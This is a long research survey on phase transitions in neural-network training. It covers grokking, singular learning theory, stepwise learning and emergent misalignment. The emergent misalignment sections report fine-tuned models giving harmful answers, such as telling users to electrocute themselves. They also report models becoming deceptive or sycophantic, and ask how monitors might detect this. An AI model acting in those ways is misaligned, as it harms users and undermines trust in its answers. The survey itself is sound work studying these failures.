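Defenders of phase-transition physics often say that the transition most worth describing is the one from memorising to generalising. The standard example is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early, does badly on new ones for a long time and then improves on them quickly. Grokking happens in networks small enough to train hundreds of times, so researchers can test theories of it more thoroughly than most. The evidence supports a real switch in the solution that training favours in the long run, but the network moves towards that solution more gradually than the accuracy curve suggests.

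### Filling in a table

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported the effect in transformers with about 400,000 parameters. The task was to complete a table, such as the one for division modulo 97, after training on some of its entries. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about size or order. With half the table used for training, accuracy on the training entries was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other entries barely rose above chance before 100,000 steps and took close to a million steps to reach the same level.

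The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. For a table of permutations, when the training set was 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point lengthened the median wait by 40% to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes the wait five to eight times as long. With much larger training sets, training and validation accuracy rise together.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, and test accuracy followed after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

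Both groups found that weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero during training, helps a great deal. Power and colleagues' networks needed less than half as much data with it as with most other changes to the training method. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (pressure towards simpler solutions). But weight decay isn't always necessary, because Power and colleagues' million-step run grokked without it.

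### A first-order transition at equilibrium

In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) derive a phase transition in the strict sense. Like Peraza Coppola and colleagues, they add noise to gradient descent to get an equilibrium.

In the simpler of their two models, a network with one hidden layer of N units receives d random numbers and learns a target function. The target depends on only one direction in the input space, through a linear term and a smaller cubic one. The order parameter is the overlap between a hidden unit's incoming weights and that direction. It is near 0 for a unit that ignores the direction, and near +1 or −1 for one that has specialised in it. The control parameter is

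u = n²σₐ² / (σ⁴dN),

where n is the number of examples, σ² is the variance of the noise and σₐ² sets the typical size of the output weights. More data, less noise or a narrower network all raise u.

The free energy of a hidden unit, as a function of its overlap, is d times a curve that combines a penalty for large weights with a reward for reducing the network's error. Here d is the number of inputs, which acts as the system size. At small u the curve is lowest at zero overlap. At u ≈ 30.2, for the chosen target, minima near +1 and −1 become just as deep. With 150 inputs, a difference of 0.1 in the curve's height between two overlaps changes their relative odds by a factor of e^15, or about 3 million.

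Past this point the hidden units don't all switch together. Each unit that specialises lowers the network's error, so there is less error for the others to remove by specialising. The minima therefore stay equally deep over a range of u while the fraction of specialised units grows. Rubin and colleagues compare this mixed phase to vapour under compression, in which every droplet that forms relieves some of the pressure. The fall in the network's error starts abruptly but is continuous. In their second model, a network that learns modular addition, the mixed phase lasts while the noise variance drops from about 0.227 to 0.175, and the error falls by 30% over that range.

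The test of the theory used 200 networks at each of several sizes. With 3,000 examples, 150 inputs and 700 hidden units, the formula for u predicts a transition at a noise variance of 0.18. The networks began to learn the cubic term at about that value, and the change was sharper in larger systems. A network in the kernel regime, where features can't change, would need about half a million examples to learn the same term.

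This is strong evidence for a phase transition in feature learning. It is weaker evidence about grokking, because the theory assumes so much data that training and test error are the same. In the modular addition model, the training set is the whole table, so there are no unseen examples to generalise to. Delayed generalisation appears only in a separate experiment with 600 examples, where networks of 700 units had a late, sharp drop in test loss. The theory doesn't include training time, so it can't predict the length of the delay.

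### Does the change sharpen with size?

Bi, Zhang and colleagues applied finite-size scaling to modular addition in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026). They treated the modulus p as the system size and the fraction of the addition table used for training as the control parameter, and kept the network the same. Their order parameter compares the variation in the network's internal representations along the five directions in which they vary most with the variation along all the others. They trained 50 networks for each combination of p and training fraction.

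The order parameter rose over a narrower range of fractions as the prime p increased. A statistic describing the spread among the 50 runs gave one curve for each p, and these curves crossed near the same fraction, about 0.42 in the most detailed measurements. The variance among runs also peaked, and the height of the peak fitted a power law in p much better than a curve that levels off. Bi and colleagues conclude that a smooth crossover is unlikely, but they can't tell whether the transition is first-order. The spread statistic showed signs of a first-order transition for the two largest primes, but the runs did not split into two distinct groups.

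Few studies of neural networks apply the physicist's test this carefully, but the detailed measurements cover only six primes, from 149 to 397, and a peak that grows over that range could level off at larger primes. Training also stopped at 40,000 steps. Because networks take so much longer to generalise as the data shrink, some just below the boundary might have generalised with more training.

### Which solution is simpler?

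Singular learning theory offers another reason why networks end up generalising. When two solutions fit the training data equally well, its free energy formula favours the one with the lower local learning coefficient (LLC). In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) propose that grokking is a move from a memorising region with a high LLC to a generalising region with a lower one. They treat the timing of this move as a separate question about training dynamics.

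The local learning coefficient (LLC) has been derived for networks that learn addition modulo p using K hidden units, each of which squares its input. In the lazy regime, where the hidden features stay random and only the output weights change, a memorising solution has an LLC between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2. In the feature-learning regime, a generalising solution has an LLC of K(3p − 1)/2.

For p = 53 and K = 1,024, these formulas give an LLC of 2,783 to 27,136 for memorising and 80,896 for generalising, the opposite of what the proposal requires. The comparison is unfair because the lazy formula treats the first layer as fixed and so omits two thirds of the weights. The generalising figure could also be too high. Cullen and colleagues point out that a trained network may effectively use fewer distinct units than it has, which would lower its LLC. This network would have to use no more than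 343 of its 1,024 units to get below even the upper memorising figure.

The evidence for a lower LLC is therefore empirical. In 100 runs with these values of p and K, the estimated LLC rose to a peak and then declined as test accuracy climbed, while training accuracy hardly changed. The estimate uses only the training data, but it reflected a change that training accuracy did not. It also kept falling after test accuracy had levelled off, so a falling LLC doesn't by itself mean that a network is about to generalise.

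### The Arrhenius test

If a barrier separates memorising from generalising, and training noise eventually carries the network over it, the delay before generalising should follow the Arrhenius law, growing exponentially with the barrier's height divided by the effective temperature.

Lakkapragada also tested this on 500 networks learning addition modulo 53 from 40% of the addition table. Only 168 grokked. For these, Lakkapragada plotted the logarithm of the wait before grokking against the estimated change in free energy and judged the slope consistent with the hypothesis, although the fit was weak. The direction of the relationship is also uncertain, because the reported slope is negative, but the formula as printed predicts a positive one. Leaving out the runs that didn't grok probably also removed the longest waits. Like the toy-model test in the previous section, this one used differences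 in free energy instead of barrier heights.

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, ran a cleaner test on a linear network with 170 parameters and two features to learn. A penalty on the weights creates a trap where the network has learned only the stronger feature and is separated from the better solution by a barrier. Networks with random starting weights learned both features in about 10 epochs, while one that started in the trap took about 5,500.

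The effective temperature of gradient descent is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Ersoy and Wiesner varied the learning rate over a tenfold range and found that the logarithm of the escape time was nearly linear in the inverse temperature (R² = 0.991). The barrier height inferred from these times is about 50 times that of the lowest pass between the two states. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the difference to the many other directions in which the parameters can move.

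So the Arrhenius law can hold in neural network training. But Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately placed the network in the trap, and a linear network can't memorise arbitrary examples the way a transformer memorises a table. They themselves suggest that "grokking" may cover several different mechanisms.

### What happens during the plateau

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their trained network adds. It uses the "clock" algorithm, with five different spacings of the numbers around the circle, which they call key frequencies. When they removed every other frequency from the network's output, its loss fell by 70%, so the remaining components were slightly harmful. They then went back over the training run with two progress measures:

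- **Restricted loss** keeps only the key frequencies, and measures how well the general circuit would do without the rest of the network.
- **Excluded loss** removes the key frequencies, and measures how well the network does on its training examples without the circuit.

| Epochs | Ordinary losses | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | The network memorises and makes no use of the key frequencies |
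| 1,400 to 9,400 | Both stay flat | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, as the general circuit grows |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | Weight decay removes the memorising components |

Most of the general circuit forms without a visible change in the ordinary losses. The network comes to rely on this circuit long before its test accuracy improves, and the sudden improvement comes during the cleanup.

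Gradual changes inside a network can produce a sudden change in its answers. Suppose that on a test question, the score the general circuit gives the right answer rises steadily from 0 to 10, while the score the memorising components give some wrong answer falls from 10 to 0. The probability of the right answer then rises from 12% to 88% in the middle fifth of the process. Before that, the network is almost always wrong, even though the circuit is growing all the time.

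The internal changes aren't perfectly even. The total size of the weights falls faster during the cleanup, and the restricted loss curve bends at about the time test accuracy starts to rise. The measures also depend on the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found by analysing the finished network. They say they lack a general notion of criticality that would let them predict when the change will come.

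### Efficient circuits and ungrokking

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* why the network ends up relying on the general circuit. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with small weights. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows, while a general circuit can handle new examples without larger weights. The general circuit is therefore more efficient above some critical number of examples. If it is also slower to learn, the network memorises first, and weight decay then gradually shifts it from the memorising circuit to the general one.

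Varma and colleagues tested the efficiency claim directly. They trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised. With more examples, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, but networks that used the general algorithm did not.

They also predicted an effect that nobody had reported, which they called ungrokking. A network that already generalises should stop generalising if it continues training on too few examples, even if all of them come from its original training set. They trained networks on the full table for addition modulo 113 and then on subsets of it. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as predicted. Near the threshold, they looked for networks that settle at middling accuracy because the two circuits are evenly matched, and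 found at least 6 clear cases in 200 runs.

Ungrokking is the best evidence that the final state depends on which solution the training set favours rather than on which one the network found first. It also raises doubt about the boundary Bi and colleagues measured, which is near 42% of the table. Varma and colleagues put their threshold somewhat below 1,500 pairs, or about 12% of the table. The networks differ, but the size of the gap suggests that the higher figure partly reflects how long Bi and colleagues trained theirs.

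This account relies on weight decay, but grokking also occurs without it. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the account is therefore incomplete, and speculate that gradient descent is itself biased toward efficient circuits.

### An equilibrium switch and the path to it

These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. When a different state comes to have the lowest free energy, the system need not move to it suddenly, as in the toy model of polygons. For example, water a few degrees below freezing can stay liquid for hours, although ice has the lower free energy.

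The data and settings stay fixed during a grokking run, and so does the equilibrium state. The transition that Rubin and colleagues derive therefore separates runs that will eventually learn the new features from runs that never will, and it can't be the sudden rise in the accuracy curve. The critical number of examples plays a similar role in Varma and colleagues' work.

Efficiency and the LLC are still different quantities. If the prior favours small weights, large weights add a term to the free energy that stays fixed as the number of examples grows, while the LLC is multiplied by the logarithm of that number. A solution could therefore be efficient but have a high LLC, or the reverse.

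The real disagreement is about the path. Researchers have proposed at least three kinds, which differ in what the plateau should look like from inside:

| Path | During the plateau | What sets the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a barrier | No lasting progress, then a quick escape | Height of the barrier relative to the noise |
| Relaxing like a glass | Slow drift with no single barrier | How slowly the parameters can rearrange |
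| Growing a circuit | Steady progress towards the general solution | How fast the circuit forms and weight decay acts |

Nanda and colleagues' main experiment is evidence against a barrier in the standard modular addition task. Their progress measures improved throughout the plateau, whereas a system waiting to cross a barrier is no closer to escaping after 8,000 epochs than after one. They also used the full training set at every step, so there was no random variation between batches to push the network over a barrier.

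The glass comparison comes from Zhang and co-authors. According to *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), they found that generalising solutions occupy a much larger volume of parameter space than memorising ones, and that the number of accessible states doesn't collapse between the two. On this view, the general solution is within reach for most of the run, but ordinary training is slow to find it. This is compatible with a slowly growing circuit, since the circuit could form through a slow drift in parameter space.

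### From modular addition to language models

The results apply only partly to language-model pretraining. Grokking requires a long period in which a network has memorised its training set but still fails on new examples. In pretraining, a language model usually sees each passage once or a few times, so it has much less opportunity to memorise its training set first. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both losses still fell sharply partway through training. A language model may therefore acquire an ability abruptly without grokking it.

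Language modelling also differs from modular addition in the circuits it uses. Varma and colleagues note that their explanation needs two well-separated groups of circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises. Language modelling draws on many circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and the researchers expect these to vary widely in efficiency and in how fast a model learns them. The total loss could then fall smoothly even if each circuit behaved like those in modular addition.

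*Omnigrok* (2022) produced grokking on other kinds of data (handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules), but the effect was weaker and required a non-standard setup. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) argues that Rubin and colleagues' framework extends naturally to small language models. This is an argument by analogy, because their derivation covers two-layer networks with simple targets at equilibrium, and pretraining ends long before anything like equilibrium.

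Looking for progress inside a model before its behaviour changes is the part of the grokking work most likely to apply to larger models. For modular addition, this took a great deal of manual work on a network with one known task, and Nanda and colleagues think larger models will need automated analysis and measures that don't depend on the task.

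## Training runs with many transitions

The grokking experiments train a small network on a single task, so there is only one transition to look for, but a language model learns many things in one run. Steiner's second objection is that a large network probably goes through so many transitions that no single one marks the turn from "naive" to "naughty". Some theories of training imply a huge number of transitions. Experimenters have found several in small transformers, but attempts to find one decisive turn towards harmful behaviour have given mixed results.

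### A smooth curve made of steps

The average loss of language models falls smoothly as they grow, yet particular abilities can appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain both facts by assuming that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces. They call these pieces quanta, but "skills" will do. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most useful skills first. The kth most common skill helps with a fraction

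p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

of all predictions.

Suppose a prediction has loss b if the network lacks the skill that the prediction requires, and a smaller loss a if the network has that skill. Once the network has learned the first n skills, its average loss exceeds a by (b − a) times the combined frequency of the remaining skills. If skill frequencies follow a power law, that combined frequency falls as n^(−α).

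The next step is to relate n to the number of training examples, T. Suppose the network learns a skill once it has seen τ examples that use it. After T examples it has seen skill k about Tp_k times, so it has learned every skill with p_k above τ/T. This makes n proportional to T^(1/(α+1)), and therefore

excess loss ∝ T^(−α/(α+1)).

The excess loss scales with the number of training steps with the same exponent if the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to 1/p_k. If network size is the limit instead, and every skill uses the same number of parameters, the excess loss scales as the number of parameters to the power −α.

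For a small example, take α = 1, b = 1, a = 0 and τ = 100:

| Examples seen | Skills learned | Loss | Drop due to the latest skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | 1 | 0.392 | 61% |
| 658 | 2 | 0.240 | 39% |
| 1,480 | 3 | 0.173 | 28% |
| 16,400 | 10 | 0.058 | 9.5% |
| 1,640,000 | 100 | 0.0060 | 1.0% |

The network learns the hundredth skill as abruptly as the first, but the resulting drop in loss is too small to notice on a loss curve. Going from ten skills to a hundred takes 100 times as much data and cuts the loss by a factor of 9.6, close to the factor of 10 that the formula predicts.

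Real language models have a much smaller exponent. Michaud and colleagues measured α = 0.083 from six Pythia models. At that value, a model must learn about 4,000 times as many skills to halve its excess loss. If the theory describes language models, Steiner was right about the number of transitions, and nearly all of them are invisible in the loss. A harmful behaviour that affects one prediction in a million would change the average loss by only a millionth of its effect on that prediction.

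Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network must determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits, out of 100, is odd or even. Extra bits identify the subtask, and the subtasks' frequencies follow the power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. These drops came at different times, with the more frequent subtasks generally learned first, and the average loss fell smoothly. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but they had built the separate skills into the data.

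The pattern is less clear in language models. The loss of the Pythia models drops at one model size on some tokens, but on most tokens it improves at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions are "polygenic": they depend on several skills, as height depends on many genes. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any smooth decline can be the sum of many small steps.

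The exponent can't settle whether training consists of many transitions either, because the wide-network theory of Howard and colleagues, in which a network learns every mode gradually, also gives α/(1+α) for data with noisy labels. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantisation model predicts the exponent for network size accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. According to *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024), Marcus Hutter derived a power law from discrete features whose frequencies follow a power law before the quantisation model was proposed.

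### Steps without thermodynamics

The quantisation model assumes abrupt learning but does not explain it. Deep linear networks offer an explanation that researchers can work out exactly. These networks have no nonlinear functions, so their layers together amount to one matrix, but training is still nonlinear because the layers multiply one another. The matrix the network has to learn splits into modes, each with a strength given by its singular value s.

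Take one mode in a network with two layers, and suppose both layers start with the same small weight w. The network's version of the mode has strength u = w². Gradient descent on the loss ½(s − u)² gives

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

While u is tiny it grows slowly, so for a long time it barely seems to change. Then it rises quickly and levels off at s. It reaches s/2 after a time of about ln(s/u₀)/(2s), where u₀ is its starting value, and takes about 2.2/s to go from 10% to 90% of s.

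| Singular value | Halfway time from u₀ = 10⁻⁶ | Halfway time from u₀ = 10⁻¹² | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 2.2 |

The network therefore learns the strongest mode first, and the loss falls in steps. On each plateau the network is near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateaus without slowing the drops between them, so the steps become sharper relative to the whole run. Increasing the logarithm of 1/u₀ sharpens these steps much as increasing system size sharpens the transition in a magnet.

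In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) conjectured that deep linear networks with very small starting weights visit a sequence of saddles in this way, and proved a theorem about the passage between the first two. They also found that very wide networks with larger starting weights, which are in the kernel regime, begin close to a global minimum and far from any saddle. The choice of starting weights can therefore determine whether there are any steps. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves the full sequence for two layers. The network stays near each saddle for a time proportional to the logarithm of the inverse starting scale, then moves to the next in a time that doesn't depend on that scale.

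The pattern also occurs in networks with more than two layers and with inexact gradients. A six-layer network in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) learned five modes in order of strength. Using random batches slowed the learning of each mode but kept the order. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) lists other simple models that behave this way, including some two-layer nonlinear networks.

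The steps come from starting near an unstable point and don't require a temperature, a free energy or a competition between sets of states. Chen and colleagues point out that removing the nonlinear function from their toy model of superposition turns it into a problem of this kind. A sudden drop in a loss curve is therefore poor evidence that the Bayesian posterior has a transition there.

The same equation shows why steps can overlap within a single network. If the kth mode has singular value 1/k and every mode starts at 10⁻⁶, then from the third mode onwards, each rise takes longer than the interval between its midpoint and the next mode's. The plateaus disappear, and there is no longer a definite count of the transitions so far.

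### Stages in small transformers

The local learning coefficient (LLC), singular learning theory's measure of a solution's complexity, gives another way to divide a training run into stages. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated it at many points during the training of two small transformers. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, and the other, with about 50,000 parameters, learned linear regression from examples in its input. They smoothed each LLC curve and placed a stage boundary wherever the curve briefly levelled off.

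This gave five stages for the language model. Its loss curve doesn't clearly show the boundaries between them:

| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | Learns common longer sequences and starts to use word position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Forms the first part of a circuit for continuing repeated text |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Completes the circuit and makes better use of earlier text |
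| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The first four stages appeared in all five runs from different random seeds. In three of them, the method split the last stage further. The regression model also had five stages in every run. Its loss curve clearly showed the first two boundaries, at about 1,000 and 40,000 steps, but not the later ones at 126,000 and 320,000.

Some changes in those later stages would matter to a safety researcher. From step 40,000, the regression model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Over the same period, many weights in its last normalisation layer went to zero and the LLC fell. The LLC also fell in the language model's third stage. Saddle-to-saddle theory can't explain these drops, because it predicts that complexity only rises. The free energy formula allows a network to become simpler at constant loss, but Hoogland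 and colleagues leave a full explanation open.

The number five depends on the network, but also on how often one saves the model, how much one smooths the curve and how flat a stretch has to be to count as a plateau. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes to show up this way. The method's main advantage over testing for abilities during training is that it doesn't require choosing an ability in advance, but someone still has to work out what each stage means. The journal version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025), calls the evidence for a link between the LLC and development "suggestive".

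### Breakthroughs hidden in the average

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for much smaller changes. An example's loss may hardly change because it falls by 0.3 through one kind of parameter movement while rising by 0.3 through another. Their method, POLCA, separates the two:

1. Choose a set of perpendicular directions in parameter space, mostly those in which the loss curves most sharply at various points in training.
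2. For each example, multiply the slope of the loss along each direction by the distance the parameters moved, and add a correction for curvature.
3. Group the examples whose losses change at similar times along the same direction.

This addresses the polygenic predictions that trouble the quantisation model, since one example can belong to several groups.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first trained a transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves revealed which digit of the answer the network was predicting, but not whether it had to carry a one. In the group that best captured carrying, only 51% of the examples involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group. They also looked for "hidden breakthroughs", which come after the average loss flattens out at about 1,000 steps. These occurred in 35.5% of the POLCA groups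 and in none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves.

They then trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and examined 30 directions. They dropped four because the average loss rose along them. In 22 of the remaining 26, at least one group had a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of places where the next word is "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause.

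The carrying result is good evidence that an average can hide the learning of a distinct skill. The 35.5% figure is weaker evidence about transitions, because Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when the curve bends most, and every curve has such a moment, however gentle the bend. Their definition sets no minimum sharpness, and they didn't test whether the bends sharpen in larger models. For each direction, they also left out the examples whose loss rose along it, nearly half of the examples in the addition task.

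### What has to vary

Part of the difficulty in counting transitions is that researchers vary different things.

| Work | What varies | What changes | Can a single run cross it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Number of examples | Solution the posterior favours | Not with a fixed dataset |
| Ziyin and Ueda | Weight decay | Solution with the lowest loss | Not with fixed weight decay |
| Jacot and colleagues | Training time | Number of modes learned | Yes |
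| Hoogland and colleagues | Training time | Trend of the LLC | Yes |
| Michaud and colleagues | Data, training time or network size | Loss on one skill | Yes, as training time passes |

Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, prove that the transition in weight decay depends on depth. Weight decay adds a penalty γ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. A simplified version of their argument takes a linear network with D hidden layers, gives every layer the same weight b, and asks it to return 1 for the input 1. The loss is then

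(1 − b^(D+1))² + (D+1)γb².

With no hidden layers, the best b is 1/(1+γ), which falls smoothly as the penalty γ rises. With one hidden layer, the best b² is 1 − γ until γ reaches 1, and zero after that. The weight b reaches zero without a jump, so this is a second-order transition. With two hidden layers, the best b is still 0.79 when γ reaches 0.397 and then jumps to zero, which is a first-order transition. Ziyin and Ueda prove the same pattern for linear networks with random noise in their hidden layers, and report experiments in which nonlinear networks follow it.

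These transitions are sharp even in a network with a handful of weights, whereas a magnet needs infinitely many spins for a sharp transition. This is because Ziyin and Ueda take the temperature to zero, so the free energy becomes the lowest value of the loss, and the solution that gives this value can change suddenly. They consider it an advantage that the theory doesn't require an infinitely large network. But the theory describes the best solution, which training may not find. With two or more hidden layers, the point where all weights are zero is always a local minimum, and a network that starts there can stay stuck for a long time. The transition also separates a network that has learned something from one that always outputs zero, which isn't the change that worries safety researchers.

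*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) varied a setting that bears more directly on safety, the strength (β) of a method that trains language models on people's preferences between answers. In Mistral-7B, the score on a set of logic questions jumped at certain values of β, and the outcome depended on the order in which the settings were applied. Two other models of about the same size had no comparable jumps in their logic scores. The paper calls its physics vocabulary "an organizing framework, not a thermodynamic assertion", which is fair, since it tested only one size of model.

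### Is emergent misalignment a single turn?

The best-known candidate for a transition from harmless to harmful behavior is emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and co-authors found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves. Treating this as a phase transition requires an order parameter that separates the harmless model from the harmful one, and the change must sharpen as the system grows.

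Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, followed the change through fine-tuning. They trained 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds. In one run of the larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference in misalignment between it and its secure-code copy stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply. The model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8. For the other model, Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

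The early plateau in DeepSeek looks like a transition, but its timing is less exact than it seems. A checkpoint is called "safe" if the difference isn't statistically significant, so a larger test might have found the change earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the effect was larger in larger models (r = 0.67), but this doesn't show that the change was sharper. A test of finite-size scaling would compare how many steps the change takes in models of different sizes.

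Edward Turner and co-authors had reported that the fine-tuned weights suddenly change direction when misalignment begins. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, using risky financial advice. At each step they compared the direction in which the weights had been moving with the direction they took next. The change in direction spiked at about step 200, but the spike didn't coincide with the rise in harmful answers, and later phases of training had many peaks whether the model was getting better or worse.

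They also alternated good and bad advice to test for hysteresis, the dependence on past history that often accompanies a first-order transition. In their initial data, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. With this data, 40 examples of good advice were enough to realign the model, and further bad advice no longer had much effect, which looked like strong hysteresis. After they matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again.

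Other measurements look gradual. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) varied the share of incorrect answers in the training data. The activity of a feature linked to a "toxic persona" was already higher at 5% and kept rising with the share. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that fine-tuning acts on a small set of internal directions from the first step. Adding activity along those directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned made it misaligned, and adding more strengthened the effect. Blocking the directions during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment. As with grokking, an internal change may therefore begin well before the behaviour appears, although these results come from different models and training data.

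A first-order transition would also need two competing solutions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules to find a solution that fitted the narrow training data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and didn't find a convincing one. Such a solution may still exist, but so far there is little direct evidence that a model jumps between two basins.

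### How many order parameters?

A single order parameter would make monitoring much easier. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested whether one overall score is enough. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and used 3,202 test items to measure eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could have very different profiles across the eight behaviours. The behaviours may still tend to rise together. If so, one number would capture much of the change, but a developer couldn't tell from it which kind of harm to expect.

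Schreiber and Goldstein's results support the same conclusion. Of 15 cases in which fine-tuning on insecure code did some damage, only five involved both misalignment and a loss of truthfulness. Truthfulness usually declined as the model learned the task, but the measure of misalignment was almost unrelated to task learning. Monitoring only misalignment would have missed eight of the 15 cases, and monitoring only truthfulness would have missed two.

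A direction inside the model might work better than a score based on its answers. Earlier work by Anna Soligo and co-authors had found that models misaligned by different datasets shared nearly the same internal direction, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this depends on the format of the data:

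| Model | Training data compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

Li and colleagues took the direction from the Olmo model trained on insecure code and removed it from the one trained on medical advice, which made the medical model more misaligned. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment, as intended. An order parameter from one kind of fine-tuning can therefore be counterproductive when applied to another.

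The change is also uneven across prompts. Before fine-tuning, Li and colleagues measured how far each test prompt was from the training data in the model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to produce more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A fine-tuned model can behave badly on one prompt and well on another, unlike a magnet below its critical temperature, which is ordered throughout.

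This evidence counts against a universal quantity that would reveal any shift towards harmful behaviour. Emergent misalignment could still be a transition, with a small set of directions serving as order parameters for one model and one type of data. But nobody has yet shown that the change sharpens with size, as a phase transition should.

### Which transitions are worth singling out

The roadmap team replied to Steiner that classifying or describing an interesting transition, such as the change from memorising to generalising, can be worthwhile even when there are many others. This is a sound defence of the research. Physicists learned a lot from the Ising model without cataloguing every transition in every material, and the early stages of Hoogland and colleagues' language model recur reliably enough to study.

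That reply is weaker for someone who wants an alarm for harmful transitions. Suppose a run has 10,000 transitions, one of which is harmful, and a detector raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. Someone will have to investigate about 100 false alarms. The harmful behaviour might also depend on several skills that the model learns at different times. If each skill is harmless by itself, there may be no single transition to catch.

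Singling out one transition is most justified when it changes behaviour on inputs that the training loss hardly covers. In the regression model's late stages, for example, performance on unusual inputs got worse while average performance improved. It also helps if the transition recurs across random seeds and model sizes, since researchers could then study it in a small model before training a large one. Consistent emergent misalignment has not recurred across model sizes so far, at least for insecure code, because Schreiber and Goldstein found it only in their largest models.

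Another reason is that a transition can be a good time to intervene, or a bad time to change something by accident. Kangaslahti and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which noisy data or a different optimiser during a transition did lasting damage to a model's performance. In five of the seven runs where insecure code caused misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein could stop training before it appeared and keep at least 90% of the model's performance on the task.

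Some transitions should also give advance warning. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) derives this for a simplified model of a copy head, a part of a transformer that copies a token from earlier in its input. As the number of training examples grows, the simplified head first goes through a second-order transition, where it starts to average over the whole input. If m measures this averaging, the free energy near m = 0 is approximately proportional to rm²/2, where r shrinks to zero at the transition. As r shrinks, the free-energy curve flattens and m fluctuates more. The variance of m grows as 1/r, so halving the distance to the transition doubles it. A researcher who knew which quantity to measure could therefore anticipate the transition. A first-order transition need not give this warning, because the old solution can remain stable even after a better one exists.

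## Important changes that are not phase transitions

Growing fluctuations can give advance warning of a phase transition, but Steiner's third objection is that many important changes in a network might not show up as phase transitions. A curve can also change steeply without a phase transition.

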